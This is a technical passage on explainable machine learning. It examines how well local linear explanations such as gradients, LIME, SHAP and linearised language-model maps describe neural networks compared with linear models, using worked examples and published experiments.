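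Networks may have many such unimportant faces. Sattelberg and colleagues grouped the linear functions of trained networks into clusters and found that this preserved much of the networks' accuracy. They conclude that the number of linear regions is an imperfect measure of a network's complexity. Many of the 10,000 different gradients on the digits could therefore be nearly alike.

A more useful measure is the largest gap between a function and its tangent within a radius r:

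$$\gamma(r,x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\bigl|h(x+\delta)-h(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla h(x)\bigr|.$$

If h is a linear model's logit, the gap γ is zero at every radius. For a ReLU network, γ is zero up to the nearest face and can grow slowly or quickly beyond it. If the curvature has a known limit, as in Proposition 6, γ has a guaranteed upper bound. Without such a limit, a researcher has to search for the point where the gap is largest.

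Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) made this search for image classifiers in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. Their h was the training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Each pixel could change by up to 8 shades out of 255. They used adversarial training, which takes one or more gradient steps to look for a small change to each training image that makes the network do worse, then trains on the altered image.

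With the same architecture and images, the largest gap was around 10 with only one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. Because the gap is measured in −log p, these correspond to factors of about 22,000 and 1.1 in the probability. Qin and colleagues explain that a network trained against a weak search can learn a loss so nonlinear that following its gradients no longer finds the harmful changes, although they still exist. A gradient explanation of such a network would be a poor guide even to images that a person could not tell from the original.

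Both figures come from networks with some form of adversarial training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compared an ordinarily trained network with two robustly trained ones, one with adversarial training and the other with a penalty on the size of its gradient. It measured each network's departure from linearity under random changes of up to 4 shades in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The departure was about two orders of magnitude smaller in the two robustly trained networks. The results varied so much between photographs that the standard deviations were larger than the averages, so an average is a poor guide to the explanation of any one photograph. Random changes are also a milder test than a search for the worst change.

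These results support the view that training can extend a network's local linearity, but not that it usually does. Lee and colleagues stress that robustness and linearity are different properties. A linear classifier with very large weights can change its decision after a tiny change to the input, yet its local explanation is exact everywhere. Adversarial training is designed to make outputs stable, and any gain in gradient stability is a side effect.

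Qin and colleagues therefore penalised γ directly. On CIFAR-10, one of their networks classified 86.8 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 51.1 per cent under their strongest attack. Ordinary adversarial training of the same architecture gave 85.1 and 48.8 per cent. These networks use a smooth version of ReLU and have no exactly linear regions, so a tangent can be made to reach further without enlarging such regions.

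The loss is an imperfect stand-in for the logit because it can overstate or understate the logit's nonlinearity. For two classes the loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the logit in favour of the correct class. If a linear classifier's logit rises from 0 to 3, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, but its tangent at 0 predicts −0.81. The gap is 0.86 even though the logit is linear. If the logit moves between 10 and 20, the loss stays below 0.00005 and looks flat, however nonlinear the logit is. A small γ for the loss therefore does not show that the weights behind a confident prediction are stable.

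### Reaching the decision boundary in one step or several

How far a network's linearity reaches also matters when someone uses an explanation to change a decision. For a linear classifier w·x + b, the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary is

$$r=-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

which moves x straight towards the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extended this to networks. Their algorithm replaces w with the gradient at x, takes the step, computes a new gradient where it lands, and repeats this until the label changes. It is a version of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. A linear classifier needs only one step because the gradient is the same everywhere. A network needs another step whenever the tangent reaches zero before the network does.

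The loan network can show this. Someone with an income of 12,000 dollars and a debt of 10,500 has a logit of −0.4, so the bank declines her. Her local weights are (1, −2), and the formula suggests an income of 12,800 and a debt of 8,900. But the debt is now below 10,000, where reducing it helps only half as much, and her new logit is −0.11. A second step with the new weights (1, −1) takes her to 13,350 and 8,350, which is on the boundary. (DeepFool lengthens the total change by 2 per cent to make sure that it crosses.)

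The algorithm can also stop after one step when the first local explanation was inaccurate. An approved applicant with an income of 40,000 dollars and a debt of 5,000 has a logit of 3 and local weights of (1, −1). The first step takes her to an income of 25,000 and a debt of 20,000. The bank would decline her there, so the algorithm stops after a change of size 2.12. The nearest boundary was only 1.57 away, at an income of 33,000 and a debt of 19,000, because debt above 10,000 counts double and her local weights did not reflect that. For someone with an income of 20,000 and a debt of 30,000, the algorithm cannot take even one step, because unit C is off, so the gradient is zero and the formula divides by zero.

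Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not always find the smallest change. For GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, the changes it found averaged 0.19 per cent of the size of the image, measured as the square root of its summed squared pixel values. Another method, which takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, needed 4.7 per cent, about 25 times as much. Two things besides curvature contribute to this gap. Following only the signs is not the shortest route even for a linear classifier, and they used the same step size for every image, chosen to be large enough to change the label of 90 per cent of them.

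When the boundary lies inside the linear region, the one-step formula, which uses only the local weights, works for a network too. Croce and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network with their penalty and could prove the smallest change that crosses the boundary for 12,596 of 12,630 test images. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a well-known iterative search, took nearly ten times as long, and for 2,330 images it returned a change at least 10 per cent larger than necessary. In the ordinary version of the network, the formula could have been relied on for about 1 per cent of images.

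### Linear maps that reproduce a language model's output

These measurements come mostly from small image classifiers, and the networks behind current chatbots are larger and built differently. Language models such as Llama 3 use smooth activation functions and multiply signals by factors that depend on the input. Their slope changes continuously, so there is no polytope in which a tangent is exact. Freezing parts of the model can still give a linear map that is exact at a single input.

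Khakzar and colleagues froze parts of image classifiers. They kept the hidden units that contributed most to a prediction and replaced every other unit with a constant, equal to its value for that image. The frozen network gives the same output for the image as the original, and they prove that it is exactly linear in some ball around the image. They use its gradient as the explanation. But this result applies only to the frozen network. If the image changes, the other units in the original network change too and no longer match the constants.

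In their tests away from the image, they checked whether the explanation ranks pixels sensibly. They removed the lowest-scoring pixels first and measured how much the output changed. On ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, the explanations did considerably better than the same scoring methods applied directly to pixels. This supports the ranking, but the ranking can be good even if the linear function predicts the new output incorrectly.

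*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applies freezing to two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and computes an output embedding from which it predicts the next piece. The method calculates the Jacobian, the matrix of all the output's slopes, while treating certain input-dependent factors as constants. Multiplying the resulting "detached Jacobian" by the input embeddings reproduced the model's output embedding with a relative error of about one in a million, whereas the ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce it.

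A model with one input illustrates this result. Let f(x) = x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This activation function is common in language models, and σ(x) acts as a gate that controls how much of x gets through. At x = 2, the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Holding the gate at 0.881 gives the linear map 0.881x, which reproduces the output exactly at x = 2. The true slope there is larger, at 1.091, because the gate opens further as x grows. Multiplying that slope by 2 gives 2.182 instead of 1.762.

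Now let x rise to 2.1:

| | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The function itself | 1.762 | 1.871 |
| Frozen gate, 0.881x | 1.762 | 1.850 |
| True slope alone, 1.091x | 2.182 | 2.291 |
| Tangent, 1.762 + 1.091(x − 2) | 1.762 | 1.871 |

The frozen map captures only about 80 per cent of the change, even when the change is made smaller, whereas the tangent captures it almost exactly. The true slope fails to reproduce the output only because it lacks the tangent's constant term. The frozen map therefore does better when tested on reproducing the output at the original input, but the true slope does better when tested on nearby inputs.

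*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* describes its result as local linearity for a particular input. Its test shows only that the linear map matches the model at that input. In a ReLU network, the local function also keeps the correct slope at least as far as the nearest face of the linear region containing the input. To test whether a language model's map holds beyond the original prompt, one would have to hold the detached Jacobian fixed, change a word in the prompt and compare the map's output with the model's. An error of one in a million on the original prompt does not indicate how large the error would be on the changed prompt.

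## Experiments that compare linear models and neural networks

To see what a network's nonlinearity does to an explanation, a researcher can train a linear model and a network on the same data and run the same explainer on both. Amparore and colleagues did this with LEAF, their software for scoring local linear explanations. They used four tabular datasets with between 10 and 279 features and trained six classifiers on each:

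- a linear classifier
- logistic regression
- a random forest
- a vote among the three nearest training examples
- a network with one hidden layer of 100 units
- a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which classifies an input by its similarity to training examples

They then explained 100 inputs per dataset with LIME and SHAP, repeating each explanation 50 times.

### Following an explanation to the decision boundary

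One of LEAF's scores, prescriptivity, measures whether someone could use the explanation to change the decision. If g has weights w, the shortest change that brings its output to one half is

$$x'-x=\frac{\tfrac12-g(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

This is the one-step formula from the previous section, applied to the surrogate. (The paper prints a version that divides by each weight separately. It would overshoot with more than one feature, so it is probably a misprint.) LEAF then queries f at the new point and computes

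$$\text{prescriptivity}=\max\bigl(0,\;1-2\,\lvert f(x')-\tfrac12\rvert\bigr).$$

A score of 1 means that x′ is on the decision boundary of f, and a score of 0 means that f gives one class a probability of 1 at x′.

In one example, a network gives a 49-year-old smoker a heart-risk score of 0.81. Changing three features as indicated by the SHAP explanation, including lowering her systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, reduces the score to about 0.49, so prescriptivity is about 0.98. An explanation of a network can therefore be accurate for a very large change, at least in one direction. Amparore and colleagues chose this case because it worked well, and warn that others do not.

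The drug dataset has ten features, and the classifiers use people's personality traits to predict whether they often consume caffeine. Here the explanations located the boundary reliably for the linear classifier and logistic regression. SHAP did moderately well on the random forest, but both explainers did poorly on the other three classifiers, including the neural network, no matter how many features the explanation contained.

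That fits the theory, but prescriptivity also rewards classifiers for being unsure. If f(x) is 0.55, an explanation that recommends no change at all already scores 0.9. For a classifier whose probabilities match the true frequencies, doing nothing scores 2 × (1 − accuracy) on average:

| Classifier | Accuracy on the drug data | Score for doing nothing | Prescriptivity in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
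| Linear | 0.583 | 0.83 | high |
| Logistic regression | 0.588 | 0.82 | high |
| Random forest | 0.788 | 0.42 | moderate with SHAP |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.828 | 0.34 | poor |
| Network | 0.904 | 0.19 | poor |
| Support vector machine | 0.925 | 0.15 | poor |

The third column is only a rough guide, since nobody checked whether the probabilities match the frequencies, but the classifiers rank in much the same order there as in the experiment. The nearest-neighbour classifier is also limited by its vote among three neighbours, which can only give 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so its prescriptivity cannot exceed 0.67 even if x′ is at the boundary.

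The drug data therefore cannot show how much of the network's poor result comes from its curved boundary and how much from its confidence. The breast cancer data would allow a fairer comparison, because logistic regression and the network are about equally accurate there (0.986 and 0.979). Amparore and colleagues also plot prescriptivity for that dataset, but their discussion of it covers only how stable the explanations are and how well they agree with f at the input.

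They also found a case in which LIME had higher fidelity but SHAP had higher prescriptivity. The random forest gave one person in the drug data a probability of 0.72. With four features in each explanation, LIME's surrogate had a local fidelity (F1 score) of 0.762 and SHAP's had 0.375, but following SHAP's weights led closer to the forest's decision boundary than following LIME's.

LEAF computes F1 over a neighbourhood as wide as the training data, whereas prescriptivity depends only on f at x′. The earlier network x₂ − |x₁| shows how far the two scores can diverge. From (2, 3), the tangent leads to (2.5, 2.5), which is exactly on the network's boundary, although the tangent's R² was only 0.22 on the largest square. A surrogate can therefore be wrong about most of its neighbourhood and still find the part of the boundary that the applicant needs. A good prescriptivity score also doesn't show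 that the surrogate has the rest of the boundary right, because it tests only one point.

### Fidelity on linear and non-linear models

LEAF's fidelity scores on the drug data differ between the network and the linear models, and an explanation that does nothing does not score well on them. LIME had high F1 scores on the linear classifier, logistic regression and the random forest, but both LIME and SHAP had very low F1 scores on the network and the support vector machine. The choice of neighbourhood favours LIME over SHAP, as noted earlier, but it doesn't explain why LIME did worse on the network than on logistic regression.

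On the heart-risk data, Amparore and colleagues also varied the number of units in the network's single hidden layer. As the number increased, accuracy rose from 0.677 to 0.865, but repeated explanations of the prediction for the same person tended to become less consistent about which features mattered. The decline in consistency was uneven, and some of the smaller networks also had unstable explanations. All of these networks are very small by current standards.

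*LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2018) compared three linear classifiers with a decision tree, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, but included no neural network. Its score is the AUC, the probability that g ranks a random point from one of f's classes above a random point from the other. A perfect ranking scores 100 per cent and guessing scores 50 per cent. The AUC was computed on test points in a ball around the input, which was widened until it included points from the other class.

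LIME scored at least 99.5 per cent for every linear classifier on every dataset. For the non-linear ones, the result depended on the data:

| Classifier | Banknotes | Breast cancer | Artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three linear classifiers | 100 | 99.5 to 99.9 | 100 |
| Decision tree | 99.0 | 85.0 | 59.5 |
| Random forest | 99.1 | 99.9 | 61.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 100 | 95.8 | 65.6 |

The artificial data produced the largest gap, but they are unusual because Adhikari and colleagues drew both classes from normal distributions with the same covariance, so the best possible boundary is a straight line. The bends that made LIME fail came from classifiers fitting noise. The nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, copies the label of the closest training example. The result may not apply to a network whose boundary bends to follow real structure in the data, as the one on the drug data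 seems to.

AUC also doesn't measure where the surrogate puts the boundary. The tangent to a logistic regression's probability can badly misplace the boundary, as shown earlier, but it still ranks all inputs correctly, so its AUC would be 100 per cent. The perfect scores for linear classifiers therefore show that LIME found the right direction, not that it put the boundary in the right place.

The paper introduces LEAFAGE, which fits its surrogate to training examples near the closest part of the decision boundary. LIME significantly outperformed LEAFAGE in 11 of 18 comparisons on linear classifiers, while LEAFAGE did better in 5 of 18 on non-linear ones. Adhikari and colleagues attribute both results to LIME's use of many samples from across the input space, which also caused its errors on the half-moons data.

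The same paper tested whether an explanation helps people predict the model's output for another input. The 86 participants saw a support vector machine's predictions about house values, with feature weights, similar examples, both or no explanation, then guessed its prediction for a similar house. Participants scored 7.20 on average with feature weights alone and 8.40 with no explanation. The weights may have been unhelpful because LEAFAGE reports the size of each feature's contribution without its sign, so participants could not tell whether a larger value raised or lowered the prediction. The study had no linear model for comparison, so its results do not distinguish confusion about this format from errors in the weights.

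### An image network with a known boundary

In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) explained a neural network that classified images and whose correct decision boundary they knew. They generated pictures of flowers from five parameters, such as petal length and colour. A flower belonged to class A if it met two linear conditions, so the boundary had two flat pieces. The network had five layers and learned to classify the pictures with 98.75 per cent accuracy.

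Individual pixels make poor explanations, so the researchers ran a variant of LIME on a compressed version of each image, produced by a second network (an autoencoder) trained to compress and reconstruct the images. The surrogate model's features were attributes such as petal length, predicted from the compressed version. The surrogate explained an average of only 21.7 per cent of the variance in the original network's class probabilities across 50 images.

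Much of this shortfall would probably have occurred even without a neural network. In a simplified experiment, Vlassopoulos and colleagues gave LIME the five parameters directly and replaced the network with the true rule, which outputs 0 or 1. LIME explained 33.9 per cent of the variance. Even with a single flat boundary, no linear function can fit a jump from 0 to 1 perfectly. If the samples follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, the best possible R² is 2/π, or about 0.64. The researchers did not run the same test on a linear classifier, so there is no linear result to compare with the 21.7 per cent.

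Distance to the boundary is more informative here. The researchers' own method searches between the input and nearby training examples of the other class, finds the closest point where the label changes, and fits a surrogate around it. They then moved each image in the direction that an explanation recommended and measured how far it had to go before the label changed:

| Source of the direction | Average distance in the compressed space |
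|---|---|
| Surrogate fitted at the nearest boundary | 0.6 |
| LIME variant | 1.0 |
| One linear model fitted to all the flowers | 1.8 |

For a linear classifier on the flower parameters, a single fit to all the flowers could recover the best direction. Here, the single fit needed three times the distance of the surrogate fitted at the boundary, so the best direction clearly differs between flowers.

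On photographs of celebrities, the LIME variant again had a low R² of 32.7 per cent, but moving in its direction reached the boundary after 2.1 units, compared with 2.0 for the method that looks for the boundary. This result resembles the SHAP case in LEAF. Vlassopoulos and colleagues suggest that a surrogate may approximate the boundary reasonably well even when it predicts the probabilities badly.

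Ordinary LIME worked better on the two small networks for tabular data. It explained 66.7 per cent of the variance on a dataset of shellfish measurements and 84.4 per cent on one of spoken accents. Its directions required 15 and 11 per cent more distance, respectively, than those of the boundary method.

### More recent comparisons

Two recent papers cover more networks but omit the linear model. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, LIME's R² for networks with the same four-hidden-layer architecture ranged from 0.24 on handwritten digits to 0.89 on a diabetes dataset. How well a linear explanation fits a network evidently depends greatly on what the network has learned, so a single verdict would not fit all neural networks.

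The paper also compares the explanation of each test input with those of its two nearest neighbours in the data, using cosine similarity (1 means the weights have the same proportions). If LIME reported slopes, every linear model would score 1. These networks averaged 0.65 on the digits (an angle of about 49 degrees), 0.96 on the diabetes data and 0.98 on Ames Housing. The linear surrogates also had their highest R² on the last two datasets, which is some evidence that surrogates with a good local fit have weights that carry over to similar inputs. However, nearby inputs share much of their neighbourhood, so LIME's explanations of them may be similar even if the network's exact gradients are not.

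*Beyond Linear Surrogates* measures how LIME's error grows as the neighbourhood widens. For its wine dataset, with 13 features, the root mean squared errors in the predicted probability were:

| Kernel width | Naive Bayes | Random forest | Network with three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.041 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.219 |
| 1.0 | 0.258 | 0.156 | 0.262 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.652 | 0.376 | 0.499 |
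| 4.0 | 0.848 | 0.545 | 0.811 |

Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. At the largest width, LIME did worse for all three models than a surrogate that always outputs one half, whose error can never exceed 0.5.

The network's error rises about thirteenfold across the table, but this does not show that its curvature is the cause. As the kernel width grows, the test points move outwards, but LIME still draws its samples from the same region. If the features are standardised, a typical test point at width 4 is about 14 units from the input, while a typical sample is less than 4 units from the average of the data. A straight line extended that far soon gives values below 0 or above 1, which a probability cannot have. The error would also rise for logistic regression, unless LIME explained its logit instead of its probability.

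The S-LIME experiment on criminal-justice records, described earlier, is a cleaner comparison in this respect. The fit was perfect for logistic regression and worse for the network. But tuning the neighbourhood for the best fit favours small regions, so the experiment doesn't show how far the network's explanations hold.

### One linear function for the whole population

The accuracies in LEAF set a limit on how far any linear explanation of the network can reach. Suppose a linear function g gives the same label as the network to a share a of the people in the drug data. The network is wrong about 9.6 per cent of people, so g must be right about at least a − 0.096 of them. If no linear classifier can do much better than logistic regression, which is right about 58.8 per cent, then a cannot be much above 0.684. The same calculation for all four datasets gives:

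| Dataset | Features | Accuracy of logistic regression | Accuracy of the network | Largest share of labels that g and the network could have in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 10 | 0.588 | 0.904 | 0.684 |
| Heart risk | 15 | 0.670 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.986 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Arrhythmia | 279 | 0.746 | 0.765 | 0.981 |

On the drug data, the surrogate for any one person must therefore mislabel nearly a third of the population, however well it fits that person's neighbourhood and whichever explainer produced it. On the breast cancer data, the network is no more accurate than logistic regression, so it may be close to linear. The accuracies don't prove this, because two equally accurate classifiers can behave differently between the data points.

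Eshbaugh directly measures how close a regression network f is to a linear function. His score λ is the R² between f and the linear function g that best imitates it over the whole dataset. For a linear model, λ is 1.

Eshbaugh first trained a network on the wavy function x·sin(x) with added noise. The network predicted the data very well, with an R² of 0.98, but λ was about zero. The best straight line through this function is flat, so it explains none of the function's variation, although a tangent at any point would fit well nearby.

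He then trained a network with layers of 32 and 16 units to predict medical insurance costs. Here λ was 0.92, so a single linear function reproduced most of the network's behaviour. But that function predicted the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear regression trained directly on the costs. Eshbaugh writes of several cases in which a faithful surrogate does worse than such a regression, but the figures he reports show this only for the insurance data.

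Linear regression has the smallest squared error of all linear functions on its own training data, so a surrogate trained to imitate a network can at best equal it there. The size of the gap, 0.11 in R², is harder to explain. If all the fits and scores used the same data, a linear correction to the network could remove that much error and raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Training would be unlikely to miss such an easy improvement, so the fits and scores probably used different samples, and chance probably contributed to the gap. The insurance result therefore illustrates that fidelity and accuracy can differ, but it is weak evidence of how much they usually do.

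Eshbaugh's last experiment examines more directly how far a linear explanation holds. He trained a network with 128 hidden units on California house prices, using only the middle 80 per cent of the income range, and then tested it on the lowest and highest tenths as well. In the middle range, λ was about 0.65, but it fell to 0.289 in the lowest tenth, so a linear description that was fair for middle incomes was poor for low ones. In the highest tenth, λ was again about 0.65, but the network predicted badly there. Its error rose from 0.519 to 0.927, and the linear surrogate, with an error of 0.841, predicted prices better than the network did.

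## What a fidelity score measures when there are many features

When there are only two features, a researcher can plot the decision boundaries of f and g and see where they differ. She can't do this with a hundred features, so she has to rely on a fidelity score, and researchers disagree about how far a high score supports the explanation. The score is an average over sample points, so what it measures depends on where those points are.

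### Where the samples lie

Suppose each of d features has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the data, and LIME runs without bins. LIME creates each sample by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to every feature of x. The squared distance D² from x to a sample is a sum of d squares that average 1 each, so a typical sample is about √d from x. The standard deviation of the distance stays near 0.7 however many features there are, so with a hundred features, nearly all samples are between 8 and 12 units from x.

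LIME's kernel is meant to give nearer samples more weight. Amparore and colleagues give the weight as exp(−D²/γ²), with a kernel width γ of 0.75√d. A sample at distance √d then has a weight of about 0.17, whatever d is. But the library's code, in the copy posted as Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, takes the square root of that expression, exp(−D²/2γ²), which raises the weight to 0.41. Garreau and von Luxburg, who followed the official code as of April 2022, use the same form.

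The code can still produce a typical weight of 0.17, because by default it centres the noise on the average of the data instead of on x. A typical applicant is also about √d from that average, so D² is about 2d. With the default quartile bins, D² is the number of features on which the sample falls in a different bin from x. This is usually about three-quarters of the features, which gives a typical weight of 0.51. Even a sample that falls in a different bin on every feature has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for x itself.

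The level of the weights hardly matters, because multiplying them all by the same number affects the fit only through the ridge penalty. To make the fit local, near samples have to count for much more than far ones, and this contrast fades as features are added. For noise centred on x and the code's kernel:

| Features | Average distance of a sample | Closest of 5,000 samples | Range of the middle 90% of weights |
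|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.07 to 0.96 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.20 to 0.70 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 0.33 to 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 29 | 0.38 to 0.44 |

An applicant who changes one feature by one standard deviation moves a distance of 1. With a hundred features, none of LIME's samples is nearly that close to the applicant's starting point, because each sample changes every feature at once.

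LIME's effective neighbourhood is the sampling density multiplied by the kernel. Its standard deviation on each feature is √(γ²/(1 + γ²)), which is 0.73 for two features and 0.99 for a hundred, so with a hundred features the kernel narrows the neighbourhood by only 1 per cent. If the noise is centred on the average of the data, the neighbourhood's centre also moves from x towards that average, by 53 per cent of the distance for two features (36 per cent with the published kernel) and 98 per cent for a hundred. With a hundred features, all applicants then have nearly the same neighbourhood, and so nearly the same explanation.

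This does no harm to a linear model, but it can ruin the explanation of a network. Take the network x₂ − |x₁| again, with standardised features and an applicant whose x₁ is 1, where the slope is −1. Then add features that the network ignores. With many samples, no feature selection and noise centred on the average of the data, LIME without bins gives:

| Total number of features | Weight on x₁, linear model x₂ − x₁ | Weight on x₁, network | R² for the network |
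|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 | −0.48 | 0.82 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −0.13 | 0.74 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.01 | 0.73 |

The 98 extra features have no effect on the network's output, yet they remove x₁ from its explanation because they widen the kernel until it covers both sides of the bend equally. R² changes little between ten features and a hundred, despite this loss. Centring the noise on the applicant helps a good deal, giving x₁ a weight of −0.83 with two features and −0.69 with a hundred.

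Narrowing the kernel does not solve this problem, because with many features the collapse to zero coefficients described earlier happens at much wider kernels. With γ set to 1, a hundred features and noise centred on x, the 5,000 samples together have less than a billionth of the weight of x itself. Garreau and von Luxburg report a related limit in their theory. For kernel widths below 1 and more than about ten features, their guarantee usually requires an impractically large number of samples.

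### Vanishing weights in image LIME

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace the instability of image LIME to sample weights that are almost zero. Image LIME switches each superpixel off with a probability of one half. With a kernel width of 0.25, their formula gives a sample with k superpixels off a weight of e^(−16k). If the image has 20 superpixels, a typical sample has ten off and a weight of e^(−160), or about 10^(−70). Even a sample with one off has a weight of only e^(−16), and only about 2 samples in 100,000 have one or none off. The ridge penalty therefore outweighs the data, and the coefficients shrink towards zero and are mostly noise.

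They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, an 18-layer network. With 2,048 samples per photograph, LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. When they repeated an explanation with another random seed, the two lists of the 20 most important superpixels scored only about 0.4 for overlap, where 1 means identical lists.

However, these weights do not match the library's defaults. According to LIME's documentation, the image version uses a width of 0.25 with cosine distance, and *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) also describes a cosine measure. With a share s of the superpixels left on, the cosine distance from the full image is 1 − √s. For s = 0.5, the distance is 0.29, and the weight is 0.50 with the square root of the kernel or 0.25 without it. With weights of that size and the default of 1,000 samples, the ridge penalty shrinks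 the coefficients by only 1 or 2 per cent.

Tan and colleagues seem to have used the other distance in their experiments, rather than cosine distance. With 40 superpixels and a width of 5, they report typical weights of about 0.45, which agrees with their formula, whereas cosine distance would give weights of almost 1. Their result therefore probably shows the effect of using a width meant for one distance with another. That mistake is easy to make, and a near-zero R² helps expose it, but the result is not evidence that image LIME fails this way with its default settings.

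Their remedy, like N-ball sampling, draws samples in proportion to their weights. At a width of 0.25, the formula switches each superpixel off with a probability of about one in nine million. If the formula is taken literally, almost every sample would be the original photograph. An explainer given the same picture 2,000 times will produce very stable explanations, so stability at this width should not count as a sign of fidelity.

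Another version in the same paper, GLIME-Gauss, adds Gaussian noise to the image without switching off any superpixels. Tan and colleagues found that its explanations fitted best at radii larger than the standard deviation of the noise. We would expect this from the geometry above, because noise in many dimensions lands much further from the image than its standard deviation in any one dimension.

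### Directions that random samples miss

Distance is only half of the problem. Suppose an applicant plans a change in some particular direction, such as a higher income with everything else fixed. One can ask what share of random directions lie within 60 degrees of hers, which is a generous definition of "similar":

| Features | Share of directions within 60 degrees | Expected number among 5,000 samples |
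|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 1,250 |
| 10 | 5.9% | 293 |
| 100 | 0.000005% | 0.0003 |

With a hundred features, about one sample in 20 million falls in that cone. Nine in ten are within ten degrees of a right angle to the planned change.

Some errors are not confined to such a cone. The bend in x₂ − |x₁| affects every input with a negative x₁, and a Gaussian sample centred on x₁ = 0 has half its points on each side of the bend, however many other features there are. Random sampling is good at finding errors that depend on one feature or on one weighted sum of features.

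They are bad at finding errors that occur only when most features stay put. Write v for the change from x, and consider the network

$$f=v_1-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(v_1-\tfrac12-|v_2|-\dots-|v_d|\bigr).$$

Each absolute value is a sum of two ReLU units, so this is an ordinary network with two hidden layers. Its tangent at x is g = v₁, which is exact within a distance of 0.5. The last term is nonzero only if feature 1 rises by more than 0.5 plus the total change in all other features. All such points lie within 45 degrees of the direction of feature 1, so with a hundred features, 5,000 samples will almost certainly contain none of them. R² would be 1 to many decimal places. But if the applicant raises feature 1 by 1 and changes nothing else, g rises by 1 while f falls by 1.

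The example is artificial, and nobody has shown that training tends to produce terms like this one. Still, the explanation is wrong about the effect of changing a single feature, which is what most people would read from a list of feature weights. A fidelity score from a few thousand random samples cannot rule out a large error in that effect.

A researcher can close this gap by deliberately querying f along the directions that matter. Testing twenty values for each of a hundred features takes 2,000 queries, fewer than a default run of LIME. But this covers only the directions she thought of. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, and testing every combination of twenty values per feature in each pair would take nearly two million queries.

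In an experiment with image classifiers, explanations with more features had higher fidelity but were less useful. Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, cut images from four collections into square patches and ran LIME on a trained network, using finer and finer grids. Local fidelity, measured here as the average closeness of the two models' class probabilities on the samples, rose with the number of patches, while prescriptivity fell. To measure prescriptivity here, they greyed out the patches that g ranked as most important until g switched to another class, then compared f and g on the resulting image.

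Both trends follow from the sampling. The method chooses how many patches to hide regardless of the total, so on a finer grid each sample hides less of the image and stays closer to the original. Sevillano-García and colleagues attribute the rise in fidelity to this. Changing the class requires hiding more patches, which moves the image further from the samples. The surrogate's score improved because the test became easier, but its prediction got worse at the point where someone might want to use it. The researchers did not test a linear model, so we cannot tell how much of the decline a linear f would also have shown.

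### What each score leaves out

A constant surrogate has perfect label agreement whenever no sample crosses the decision boundary, and with many features this can happen even when the neighbourhood extends well past the boundary. If a flat boundary lies at a distance of 1 from x and points are drawn evenly from a ball of radius 2 centred on x, the share of points beyond the boundary is 20 per cent with two features, 4 per cent with ten, and about 4 in 100 million with a hundred. With a hundred features, a researcher who draws 5,000 points will almost certainly find perfect agreement for a constant surrogate. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature puts 16 per cent of the samples beyond the same boundary for any number of features, so agreement depends on the shape of the neighbourhood as well as its size.

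In a one-sided neighbourhood, the F1 score depends heavily on which class counts as positive. Suppose f approves one of 100 sampled applicants and g declines all of them. F1 is 0 if approval is the positive class and 0.995 if refusal is. Sevillano-García and colleagues criticise LEAF's use of F1 partly because they expect most neighbourhoods to be imbalanced in this way, since points near x tend to share its class.

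They also object that F1 counts it as an error when a surrogate gives 0.49 and f gives 0.51, a near miss like variant 3 in the earlier loan table. That is too strict if g only has to approximate f's output, but the error is worth counting if the applicant wants to know where approval begins.

Scores based on the raw difference between f and g need no threshold, but they are misleadingly high wherever f is nearly constant. Suppose f's probability stays between 0.90 and 0.94 throughout a neighbourhood, and g is the constant 0.92. The REVEL score, 1 minus the average difference, is at least 0.98. For some of their tests, Tan and colleagues use 1/(1 + MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error. That score is above 0.999, even though R² is zero or negative.

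R² is therefore low for the empty explanation, but, as in the loan table, it can also be low merely because f varies little. Suppose f has a slope of 0.1 along one feature plus small wiggles with a standard deviation of 0.02, and g reproduces the slope exactly. If the samples have a standard deviation of 1 on that feature, R² is 0.96. If they have a standard deviation of 0.1, R² is 0.20, even though the surrogate and its typical error are the same.

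Many features make this worse, because each one contributes only a small part of f's variation. Let f be the plain sum of d standardised, independent features, with x on the decision boundary, and let g be the same sum with the sign of one weight reversed:

| Features | R² | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 79.5% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 93.6% |

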